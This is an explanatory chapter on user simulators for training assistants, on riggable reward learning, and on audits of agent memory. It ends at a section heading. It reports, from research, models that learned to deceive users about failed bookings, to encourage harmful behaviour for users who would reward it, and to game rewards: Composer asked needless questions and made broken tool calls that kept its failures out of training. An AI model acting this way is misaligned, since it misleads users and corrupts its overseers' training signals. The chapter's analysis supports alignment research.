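A preference label compares finished responses, but an assistant also has to learn how to hold a conversation, including when to ask Ruth who should get the report. Learning this by trial and error can take thousands of conversations, far more than most developers can arrange with people, so many have a language model play the user.

### Building a simulated user

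The developer starts by giving the simulated user a goal. In τ-bench, a widely used set of customer-service tasks, the goal comes in a short private instruction. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one in which the customer, Yusuf Rossi, wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat, or only the thermostat if the shop doesn't have the right keyboard. The instruction can also include a persona (Yusuf is "detail-oriented") and rules on what to reveal, such as giving no details until the agent asks.

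The simulator is given the goal and the agent isn't, so the simulator's answers are real evidence about that goal. But whoever wrote the task chose the goal, and the conversation contains no evidence about what any actual customer wants.

A simulated user writes the user's turns and can also judge the result, for example by rating the agent afterwards. A developer can instead have another model or ordinary code do the judging.

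Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, used a simulator only for the user's turns. During training, their agent attempted each task eight times, with GPT-4o playing the customer and reacting to whatever the agent did. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise. The training method then compared each reward $r_i$ with the others in its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

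Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The software doesn't train the agent to imitate the simulated customer's words, but those words still determine which situations the agent practices and which of its choices lead to reward.

The 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on retail tasks rose from 47.6% to 72.6% in tests where another model played the customer. But the training set had 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, the same numbers as τ-bench, so the model may have been trained on the test tasks. On telecom tasks, which weren't in the training set, its success rate rose only from 24.8% to 28.3%. The researchers had also dropped a requirement that the agent tell the customer certain facts, because it interfered with learning to use the tools. An agent could earn full reward without answering a customer's question about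 stock.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, used models for both jobs. To score a single response $m_j$, their software has GPT-4o-mini play the user for the next few turns, then scores the whole conversation:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{future turns}}\big[R^*(\text{conversation}\mid g)\big]$$

Here $g$ is the user's goal. $R^*$ is a score for the finished work plus a model judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. A clarifying question can therefore score higher than an immediate answer if the simulated user's reply leads to a better result.

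### How simulators differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulators playing the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. Three people completed each task, and GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

The researchers combined their measurements into a User-Sim Index, the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of these compare habits in conversation. If a habit has an average rate of $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

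$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100.$$

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite phrase, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48. The fifth score compares how often the agent succeeded on tasks of similar difficulty, and the sixth compares ratings of the same conversations. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator overall:

| Part of the index | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Between groups of people |
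|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| How the customer gives information | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Uncertainty and clarifying questions | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reactions when things go wrong | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success rate | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Average (the index) | 76.0 | 92.7 |

Communication style accounts for over 40% of the gap between the two totals. It includes habits like using dashes, which probably matter less to an agent than what the customer reveals, so a developer should look at the separate scores as well as the index. The habit scores also compare averages across many conversations, so a simulator could match people's overall rate of frustration and still express frustration in the wrong places.

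Simulators tended to reveal more at once than people did. On a set of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words into its first two messages, compared with 32% for people. In one return task, a person identified himself by typing "Daiki Johnson 80273", later wasn't sure which order he meant, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences and finished in three turns.

The simulated users also pushed back less than people did. When the agent opened the wrong booking, one person repeated that it was wrong. GPT-4o, playing the user, apologized, asked for help and moved on to another request. GPT-4o changed its approach or request in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people, although this count relies on matching phrases and includes changes unrelated to errors. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose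 simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest.

As a judge, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale and its overall performance higher by 18%, but it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check. Some of them may have missed a mistake in the database, but a developer who trains on such a check can't assume it measures user satisfaction.

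Better prompting didn't solve the problem. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. It became less polite and revealed less at the start, as intended, but it also expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The human data has weaknesses too. The participants were acting out someone else's request, and GPT-5 screened their sessions for quality. In a check of the screening, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 sessions that a researcher had accepted, so the human data may lean toward behavior that a model rates as plausible. None of the 31 simulators is from the newest generation of models, which may behave differently.

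### Results that depend on the simulator and the user

Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched simulators between two tests could mistake the 9-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria also completed 18 of the tasks, chosen to cover six levels of difficulty. A task's level depended on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five runs, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three. Across all levels, success averaged 50% with simulated customers and 45.2% with Americans. These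 averages are close because the gaps at individual levels, which averaged 15.1 points in size, went in both directions and partly cancelled out.

Some of that gap is probably chance. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks were likely just hard. When the researchers asked the simulator to be less polite and ran the tasks again, 11 of the 18 moved to a different level.

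Chance in the simulated runs is less likely to explain differences between groups of people, because the researchers compared every group with the same runs. The average gap was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the Black speakers (39.4%) than with the white speakers (50.6%). Among participants aged 18 to 34, the gap was 18.9 points for both speakers of African American English and Indian participants, compared with 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English. The less polite simulator matched speakers of African American English and Indian participants more closely but speakers of Standard American English less closely, so one simulated customer may not be able to represent all these groups.

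The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to see who had caused each failure. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the failures with people, where the customer was usually the cause. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would learn much more about the agent's own errors than about how it copes with a customer who misunderstands something or leaves it out.

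### Why purpose-built user models score both high and low

Assistants learn to write complete, orderly answers, which makes them unrealistic stand-ins for users. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained UserLM-8b on the users' side of 343,951 real ChatGPT conversations. A detector of AI-written text rated its messages 80% likely to be human on average, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained models to match a person's opinions and feelings. In their test, 111 people answered a Reddit post and compared their answer with those of three models. They judged HumanLM's answer the most similar to their own in 41.4% of cases, more often than that of either of the other two models.

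Yet in the τ-bench comparison, UserLM-8b scored 62.0 and a version of HumanLM scored 46.9, while plain GPT-4o scored 71.2. The tests asked for different things:

| Test | What the model had to do | What counted as human-like |
|---|---|---|
| UserLM-8b's own tests | Carry on a chat, given only a broad goal | Varied wording, revealing a request gradually, ending the chat when a person would |
| HumanLM's own tests | Respond to a post, article, email or chat as a real user would | The same opinions and main points as the real response |
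| User-Sim Index | Play a customer with exact details, such as order numbers | The same habits, agent success rates and ratings as people on the same tasks |

A model can sound like a person and still play a particular customer badly. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent, and it put nearly twice as many names, codes and order numbers into each message as people did. The HumanLM version had learned from opinions on Reddit, which are poor preparation for playing a customer with a specific task, such as returning an air purifier.

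Researchers disagree about what it means when an assistant does worse with these models. GPT-4o's score on coding and math problems fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when UserLM-8b replaced GPT-4o as the user, and Naous and colleagues consider the lower score a more realistic estimate. Zhou and colleagues also found that agents did worse with purpose-built models, worse even than with people, but they attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions. The second explanation has better support for customer service, because Zhou and colleagues had people do the same tasks. A simulator that garbles its own request will also lower the assistant's score, so a lower score doesn't by itself show that the simulator is more realistic.

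### Following the script

A developer can also check whether a simulator followed its instructions, regardless of whether it resembled a person. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, had Claude Opus 4.8 turn the simulator's private instructions for each of 375 tasks into a list of yes-or-no criteria, all of which the simulator must meet for a conversation to pass. With an average of 5.7 criteria per task, a simulator that met each one 97% of the time would pass about 84% of conversations. The best of the seven simulators they tested passed 86.4% of conversations.

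GPT-5.5 was the agent in every conversation, but its average reward ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the simulator. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulator had broken its instructions. The simulators' most common mistake was giving information before the agent asked for it. For example, one simulated customer opened with a name and phone number that the agent was supposed to request. This type of mistake lowered the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average, so it is very hard to detect from the agent's score.

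Developers need to test whether a simulator behaves like a real customer as well as whether it follows its script. The rule about waiting to be asked is a guess by the benchmark's designers about how customers behave, and a real person who opens with an order number would break it. A simulator could also obey every rule and still write long, courteous paragraphs that few customers would write.

Claude Opus 4.8 also graded the conversations, and it missed some violations. On the telecom tasks, where the software records the customer's actions, the simulator skipped a required action in 54 conversations. In 23 of them, the grader still marked every criterion as met.

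### An agent that never learns to ask

A simulated user that gives information too early may do more harm in training than in testing. Suppose a developer trains Ruth's assistant to send reports. The assistant gets a reward of 1 for sending a report to the right people and loses 0.05 if it asks a question first. When a request doesn't name the recipients, the assistant guesses them correctly 70% of the time.

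| What the assistant does | Reward if the request names the recipients | Average reward if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the report immediately | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Asks first | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If every simulated user names the recipients, asking for them always lowers the reward, so training will discourage it. If 60% of real users then leave the recipients out, the assistant will send 18% of all reports to the wrong people, despite a perfect record in training. The best policy would be to ask only when the recipients are missing, but the assistant never saw a request without them in training.

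Removing the penalty for questions wouldn't be enough. With a reward of 1 or 0, as in MUA-RL, all eight attempts at a complete request would earn 1 whether or not the assistant asked anything. Each attempt's reward would equal the group's average, so training wouldn't change how often the assistant asks questions.

Actual simulators fall between this extreme and real users. In the successful conversations Jain and Sandhu studied, the agent asked 0.26 fewer questions and made 1.06 fewer tool calls on average when the simulator gave information too early. It therefore earned the same reward with less practice at finding things out. They didn't train an agent on these conversations, so they haven't shown how much skill it would lose.

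### Training on simulators, testing on people

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small assistant against different simulators and kept everything else the same. In a study with 283 people, the copy trained with an ordinary model playing the user beat the untrained assistant 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. Its rewards had risen during training, but only because it had got better at talking to that simulator. The copy trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages beat the untrained assistant 58.1% of the time.

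The first copy would have looked better if judged only on a benchmark. On WildBench, where models judge responses to real users' requests, it beat the untrained assistant 55.4% of the time. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also reports gains on WildBench for assistants trained with each of three simulators, but such gains may shrink or disappear when people use the assistants.

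The better simulator in this study was trained in much the same way as UserLM-8b, which did badly as a τ-bench customer. In open-ended chat, a simulator has fewer exact details to keep track of, and realistic reactions matter more. On WildBench, the better simulator's advantage over the role-playing model was largest for creative writing and insignificant for math and coding.

Training with role-playing simulators can still produce an assistant that people prefer. In *CollabLLM*'s study, 201 people wrote documents with one of three assistants. Those who used the trained assistant were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original model, and spent 10.4% less time. *CollabLLM*'s reward explicitly favored engaging, efficient conversations, whereas Suh and colleagues used judges' overall ratings of quality. That might explain the different results, but the tasks and models also differed.

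The trained assistant also asked more questions than it needed to. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. One participant complained of having to repeat information.

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, addressed the problem of overly forthcoming users directly. They started with detailed descriptions of images, removed some of the details and turned the rest into a short request. The simulated user knew the full description, but its instructions were never to volunteer anything. In some conversations it also ran out of patience, so the assistant couldn't simply ask about everything. The assistant then wrote a description for an image generator, and its reward was the share of the missing details it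 had recovered, with important details counting for more:

$$\text{reward}=\frac{\text{importance of the recovered details}}{\text{importance of all the removed details}}$$

The assistant could earn this reward only by asking or by guessing well.

The skill carried over to people. In 456 sessions, 76 participants tried to reproduce reference images. With the trained assistant, they got significantly closer matches, answered fewer questions and spent less time. So training on simulated users can teach an assistant to ask good questions, if the simulator makes it ask. But the participants had a fixed picture to aim for. Asking well may be harder to learn for cases like Ruth's, where the user may not have decided who should see the report until the assistant brings it up.

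Few developers can run a study with people for every new version. A cheaper check is to test the assistant with a simulator that wasn't used to train it. Suh and colleagues found that assistants trained with role-playing models did much worse when tested with a simulator trained on real messages, while the assistant trained with that simulator did well with the role-playing models. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. If the agents rank differently when tested with people, the developer shouldn't rely on the simulator's ranking.

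## When a system gains by changing what the user says

Ruth's assistant gained nothing when it mistook its own note for her request. That loop was passive. The software mislabeled a guess and later programs counted it as evidence, so correct labels would have prevented the error. A loop is active when the developer rewards a system according to the user's answer and the system can influence that answer. Correct labels don't help much in an active loop, because the words do come from the user.

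Suppose the assistant asks whether Ruth wants a quick report or a thorough one, then writes the kind she chooses. A quick report earns it a reward of 10 and a thorough one earns 4, because a thorough report gives readers more to complain about. If it asks neutrally, half of users say "quick", and its expected reward is

$$0.5\times 10+0.5\times 4=7.$$

If the system asks "I'll keep it quick, shall I?", 90% of users say "quick" and the expected reward is 9.4. Training can produce this behavior just by trying both phrasings and reinforcing the one that scores better. Anyone reading the log will see that users typed every answer themselves and always got the report they asked for.

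### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyzes agents that learn what to aim for while they are acting. A reward function $R$ scores a complete history $h$, which contains everything the agent did and observed. A learning process $\rho$ gives the probability $P(R\mid h,\rho)$ that $R$ is the right reward function after that history. The two candidates in Ruth's case are $R_Q$, which gives 10 for a quick report, and $R_T$, which gives 4 for a thorough one. Her answer settles which one applies.

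Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, $h_m$ the history so far, and $\xi$ the agent's initial beliefs about its environment. The process is unriggable if the expression

$$\sum_{h}P(h\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R$$

has the same value for every policy, whatever has happened so far. This is the average of the reward functions, weighted by how likely the agent is to end up with each. If the agent can change that average, the process is riggable. The neutral question gives $0.5R_Q+0.5R_T$ and the leading question gives $0.9R_Q+0.1R_T$, so Ruth's assistant has a riggable process.

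Armstrong and colleagues also define a stricter property. A process is uninfluenceable if there is a fixed rule $\eta$ that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each possible environment $\mu$, such that

$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi).$$

If a rule determines the right reward function for each environment, the agent's actions can change what it knows about the environment, but not which reward function is right. If no such rule exists, the process is influenceable.

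An unriggable process can still be influenceable, although every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. In one of the paper's examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the rewards but not the sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. White winning is still the goal half the time and black winning the other half, so the process is unriggable. The agent still gains by making the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. An auditor who checked only the average would miss this. Similarly, an assistant could change the minds of equal numbers of users in each direction between "quick" and "thorough" while the overall split stayed at 50:50.

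A partial converse holds. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, given a large enough set of environments. The agent's best behavior is the same under both. This helps little in the chess case, because the agent would still lose on purpose.

An agent can also benefit from not asking. In one small simulated world, an agent chose between money, worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. It could ask either parent which career was right, and each move lowered its score by 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned to avoid them and take the money. Until it asked, the software scored it half as a banker and half as a doctor, so it got 4.9, whereas its score as a doctor alone would have been −0.1.

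### Scoring against the neutral question

The paper proposes defining the reward by what would have happened without the agent's influence. Suppose an agent is told to maximize the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximize the reward the person would have written had the agent never been turned on, it gains nothing by forging the note.

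For Ruth's assistant, this means scoring each report by what the user would have said to the neutral question. Suppose that the leading question moves people only toward "quick", and that the wrong kind of report earns nothing:

| Answer to the neutral question | Answer to the leading question | Share of users | Reward by the answer given | Reward by the neutral answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | Quick | 50% | 10 | 10 |
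| Thorough | Quick | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| Thorough | Thorough | 10% | 4 | 4 |
| Average | | | 9.4 | 5.4 |

Asking neutrally still earns 7, so the leading question now costs the assistant 1.6 instead of gaining it 2.4.

Nobody can observe how the same person would answer both the leading and the neutral question under the same conditions. As with suggested replies, the developer can instead put each question to a randomly chosen group and compare the answers. 400 answers to the neutral question would be enough to estimate the share of people who say "quick" to within about 5 percentage points. But the developer still couldn't tell which of the people who said "quick" to the leading question did so because of its wording.

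A model could predict each user's neutral answer, but the developer would then be scoring the assistant against another guess. If a quarter of the supposedly neutral answers in its training data came from leading questions, the model would predict that 60% of users want quick reports. Someone also has to decide what counts as neutral, since the order of the options or an earlier conversation may already have influenced Ruth. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that developers would have to decide a great deal in advance, and that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. This is a serious drawback, because people need to be able to correct a system.

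A cruder option is to give the assistant a reward of 7 for either kind of report. Both questions then produce the same reward, so training does not favor the leading one. The developer would need to estimate how much harder thorough reports are to do well, and keep that estimate up to date.

### Incentives that a training method can reveal

A developer can also create this problem without changing the reward. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that change the data they later receive. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks more accurately by improving its predictions for its current audience or by changing that audience to one whose clicks are easier to predict. They call an incentive for a behavior "present" if the behavior would improve performance, and "hidden" if the learner would still not pick it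 up, however much it trained. A recommender that gets no feedback on the later effects of its choices may have no way to learn that driving some readers away improves its predictions.

"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" tested whether learners act on such incentives, using a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 in the current round but raises it by 1 in the next. The agent was rewarded only for the current round, so it should never have cooperated, and with simple training it almost never did. The paper then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often cooperated. The reward was the same as before, but the copying step favored agents that were benefiting from their own earlier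 cooperation.

In a simulated news service, the same training method improved accuracy faster but also made readers' interests drift further. The simulation had this drift built in, so the result doesn't show how much real readers would change. A proposed fix rotated the learners among several copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from its own influence. It worked in the simple game but not in the news service.

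A product team that tests several versions of an assistant for a month and keeps the one with the happiest users does something similar to the copying step. If one version happens to lead users toward requests that are easy to satisfy, the team may select it for that reason without realizing it.

### When good advice changes what someone wants

Krueger and colleagues did not want to prevent every change in people's preferences, since some come from good arguments or evidence. Suppose the assistant truthfully tells users that most of their readers open reports on a phone, and 90% of users then choose a quick report. The average reward function has shifted exactly as it did with the leading question, so this also meets the formal definition of rigging. Scoring against the neutral question would penalize the assistant for telling people something useful.

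Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, address this by letting the person's reward function change over time, partly in response to what the AI does. They say that a policy $\pi$ influences someone if

$$\mathbb{P}(\theta_0,\ldots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)\neq\mathbb{P}(\theta_0,\ldots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

where $\theta_t$ is the person's state of mind at time $t$, including their preferences, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. The definition covers teaching and therapy as well as manipulation, so the developer still has to decide which changes are acceptable.

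They compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count. All eight either give the AI a reason for influence that the person may not want or make it too cautious to be of much use. Suppose that Ruth preferred thorough reports in January and, after months with the assistant, prefers quick ones:

| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Ruth in January | The assistant may hold her to a preference she has good reason to drop |
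| Ruth at each moment | It pays to move her toward whatever is easiest to satisfy |
| Ruth at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Ruth as she would have become without the assistant | The assistant gets no credit for improving her judgment |
| Every version of Ruth that could arise | Often the only permitted action is to do nothing |

Scoring an AI by the user's preferences at each moment can reward it for influence that the user objects to at first. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob rates his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each later exposure at +100. An AI that maximizes the sum of his ratings over three or more steps can be expected to convert him. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome, so the ratings alone aren't enough to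 determine whether it was legitimate.

Facts outside the formula can help, such as whether the assistant's statements were true and whether it left out anything important. A developer could also retrain a copy of the assistant with the rewards reversed, so that thorough reports earn 10. If the copy stops mentioning phones and starts telling people how much their readers value detail, the reward probably shaped the original advice.

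Such influence may be harder to notice in systems that learn one person's preferences in detail. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which long interaction turns the system's objectives into the user's own wishes.

### Manipulation learned from user feedback

In the best-known experiment on active loops, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on approval ratings from simulated users. The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in most of the settings. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users who wanted to hear that their drug use or violence was fine. In another setting, where a booking tool returned an error that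 the user couldn't see, the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

In the therapy conversations, the researchers also varied how many users would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% would, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and gave it to them, while giving everyone else proper advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity were the same as before training.

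Their attempts to fix this worked only partly. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, reduced the harmful behavior very little but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking conversations, the model trained on the filtered data replaced its lies with subtler attempts to talk people out of booking.

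The researchers designed the simulated feedback so that some users would reward harmful answers, and they call one of their settings unrealistic. The results therefore show what models can learn when such feedback exists, not how common such feedback is. They got similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. A follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), adapted three of the settings. Two of them had contained only users who reward manipulation, so it added users who don't. It found that whether safety training reduces or increases harmful behavior depends on how the environment is designed, so a developer can't assume that a fix that worked in one product will work in another.

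A milder version has since appeared with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly to earn heart reactions, then tested them on live traffic with at least a million prompts per version. The version trained most strongly for hearts earned 28% more of them. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%, because people often leave a heart at the end of a friendly conversation. In some conversations it said goodbye turn after turn.

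Hearts are rare, so the 28% gain amounts to only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. Over the same number of replies, the model said "bye" about 2,080 more times. Its helpfulness score from a separate reward model fell by 16%. Training with a third as much weight on hearts increased them by 9.7% and lowered the helpfulness score by 4%, without the repeated goodbyes.

Newer fixes are meant to correct the feedback during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds penalties written in plain language as training proceeds. A run on counseling conversations had accepted 13 penalties by step 195, including one for asking two or more separate questions at once. The penalty descriptions also include steering people toward interpretations the assistant had already chosen, which is close to what the leading question does.

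Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, instead tell the model during training how reliable each piece of feedback is, then tell it after deployment that a reliable evaluator is watching. When they deliberately rewarded agreement with the user, this method led to better behavior than ordinary training on the same feedback. But the developer must know which feedback is unreliable, and a successfully manipulated user may look just like a satisfied one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that most proposals for training models not to manipulate have had mixed success or need cumbersome evaluations.

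### Training Composer on its users

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) argued that a deployed model should keep learning from its own conversations. Cursor had already trained its Tab feature on users' acceptances, and in 2026 it extended this training on user responses to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, and tests it for regressions before release. A full cycle takes about five hours.

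In live comparisons for Composer 1.5, they report that the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. These are useful improvements, but an agent can also raise the first figure by avoiding difficult edits. Suppose users keep 80 of an agent's 100 edits, including four of the ten riskiest. If the agent stops making those ten, the share kept rises to 84% even though the agent has done less work.

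Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. This incentive never reversed, and Composer would have made far fewer edits if Cursor hadn't noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward. Suppose an edit scores 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if they don't, while a question scores 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept has an expected reward of −0.2, so a question scores better even if the request is clear. With a penalty of 0.3 per question, the agent would ask only when the edit's chance of being kept was below 35%.

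Composer also learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded examples containing such calls, which kept those failures out of the training data. If an agent fails 30% of its tasks and half of those failures are discarded, its measured success rate rises from 70% to 82%. Cursor now counts broken calls as negative examples. For a later version, Composer 2.5, Cursor describes a more targeted method that inserts a hint at the turn where a mistake occurred and trains the model on that turn alone. This should help with faults the developers have already identified.

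Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with. In their account, a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but people trying to get work done will object, and each trick becomes "a bug report". The argument is strongest for coding, where broken code causes trouble for whoever accepted it. But it depends on the reward capturing what users want, and the needless questions arose because the reward didn't. Cursor's monitoring, rather than users' objections, caught those questions, and Meta's researchers found the goodbyes by reading the replies while the hearts were still going up.

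Users can expose a trick only if they notice it and object to it. Someone who believes a false flight confirmation won't complain until they reach the airport, and by then the model may already have been rewarded. Manipulating a small group of users can even look like progress. If a model raises satisfaction from 40% to 90% among the 2% of users it can manipulate, overall satisfaction rises by one percentage point, and a team that looks only at the average will probably release the model.

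## How to test for a collapsed signal and restore it

Ruth's assistant could have satisfied users, few complaints and a detailed record of her wishes that the model mostly wrote itself. To find out, its developer has to check where the record came from and what happens when parts of it change. Five tests can help, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

| Test | What it detects | What it misses |
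|---|---|---|
| Trace each recorded wish to the user's words | Wishes that nothing the user typed supports | Influence on what the user typed |
| Delete model-written text and repeat the decision | Decisions that depend on that text | Guesses that the model can make again without it |
| Plant suggestions that the user never accepts | Software that turns suggestions into decisions | How often this happens in ordinary use |
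| Withhold suggestions from a random group | How much suggestions change what users ask for | Which answer users would stand by |
| Compare model labels with people's answers | The average error in the labels | Errors that people and the model share |

### Tracing wishes to the user's words

An auditor starts with a random sample of entries that state what a user wants, chose or approved, and looks for the user's exact words behind each one. Software can do the matching. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026), which built test questions from agents' logs, accepted a quotation only if it matched exactly one passage in the source. This rule rejects invented quotations and phrases like "yes, please" that could come from many messages. A person still has to check that the words support the entry. For example, "Take the 9:40, please" would match Ruth's message but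 wouldn't show that she likes aisle seats.

The quotation should also come from a message that the log marks as typed. Accepted suggestions and speech transcripts should be counted separately, because a model supplied their wording.

Suppose the auditor can trace 340 of 400 entries, or 85%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. But agents may rely on some entries far more than others. If they use each traceable entry twice a month and each untraceable one 20 times, traceable entries account for only 36% of uses. The auditor should therefore report both the percentage of entries that are traceable and the percentage of uses they account for.

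Some memory software attaches citations to its entries, which makes them easier to trace, but the citations can be incomplete. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 memories that two systems had written from long conversations. When a memory's citations didn't support it, a search of the earlier conversation found enough support in nearly 60% of cases. Between 17% and 21% of all the memories remained unsupported. These figures imply that an auditor who read only the citations would have rejected about half the memories, including many that the conversation supported.

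A memory can also combine true facts into a claim that nobody made. In one of Liu and Zhao's examples, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job", an auditor needs evidence that the job was the reason, as well as evidence of the move and the job. Models let through between 59% and 89% of unsupported memories. Liu and Zhao also took their reference labels from models, so a developer who copies the method should have people check part of the sample.

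Tracing is impossible if the software discarded the sources. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, points out that an auditor can then inspect only the memory's current contents and must guess what led to a past action. *REMORA* (2026) describes a voice assistant that avoids this by storing the speaker's original words and a link to the transcript beside each summary, so the user can check them too. Outsiders can sometimes audit the memory as well. Dash and colleagues obtained ChatGPT memories from people who had requested their own data under European privacy law, and the files linked each memory to the message that triggered it.

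### Deleting the model's text

An untraceable entry may do no harm if no decision depends on it. To check, the developer removes the model-written notes and summaries from the input to a past decision and has the model decide again. Everything before that decision should stay unchanged because, as *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) explains, an agent that repeats a whole task may act differently later for reasons unrelated to the deletion. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) tests search agents in a similar way, by deleting one document at one step and replaying the task from there.

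The developer needs to run each version several times, because a model's answer can also change by chance. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) counts a drop as a reduction only if the decision occurs at most half as often after the deletion and the 95% intervals for the two rates don't overlap. Suppose Ruth's assistant emails the team in 18 of 20 runs with its notes and in 3 of 20 without them. The intervals run from about 70% to 97% and from 5% to 36%, so by this standard the notes mattered.

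A decision that stays the same is harder to interpret. The guess may remain in another summary, or the model may make it again from Ruth's old reports. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested how well deletion could identify whether a model's claim came from the documents it was given. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models. Removing all the documents scored between 0.62 and 0.75. Deletion measures how much a text contributes to an answer, and a text can contribute very little if the model has the same information elsewhere.

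The developer should therefore delete all the model-written text at once before testing single items. A second useful test is to delete Ruth's own messages and keep the notes. If the assistant still sends the report to the same people, her words had little effect on the decision.

### Planting suggestions that nobody accepts

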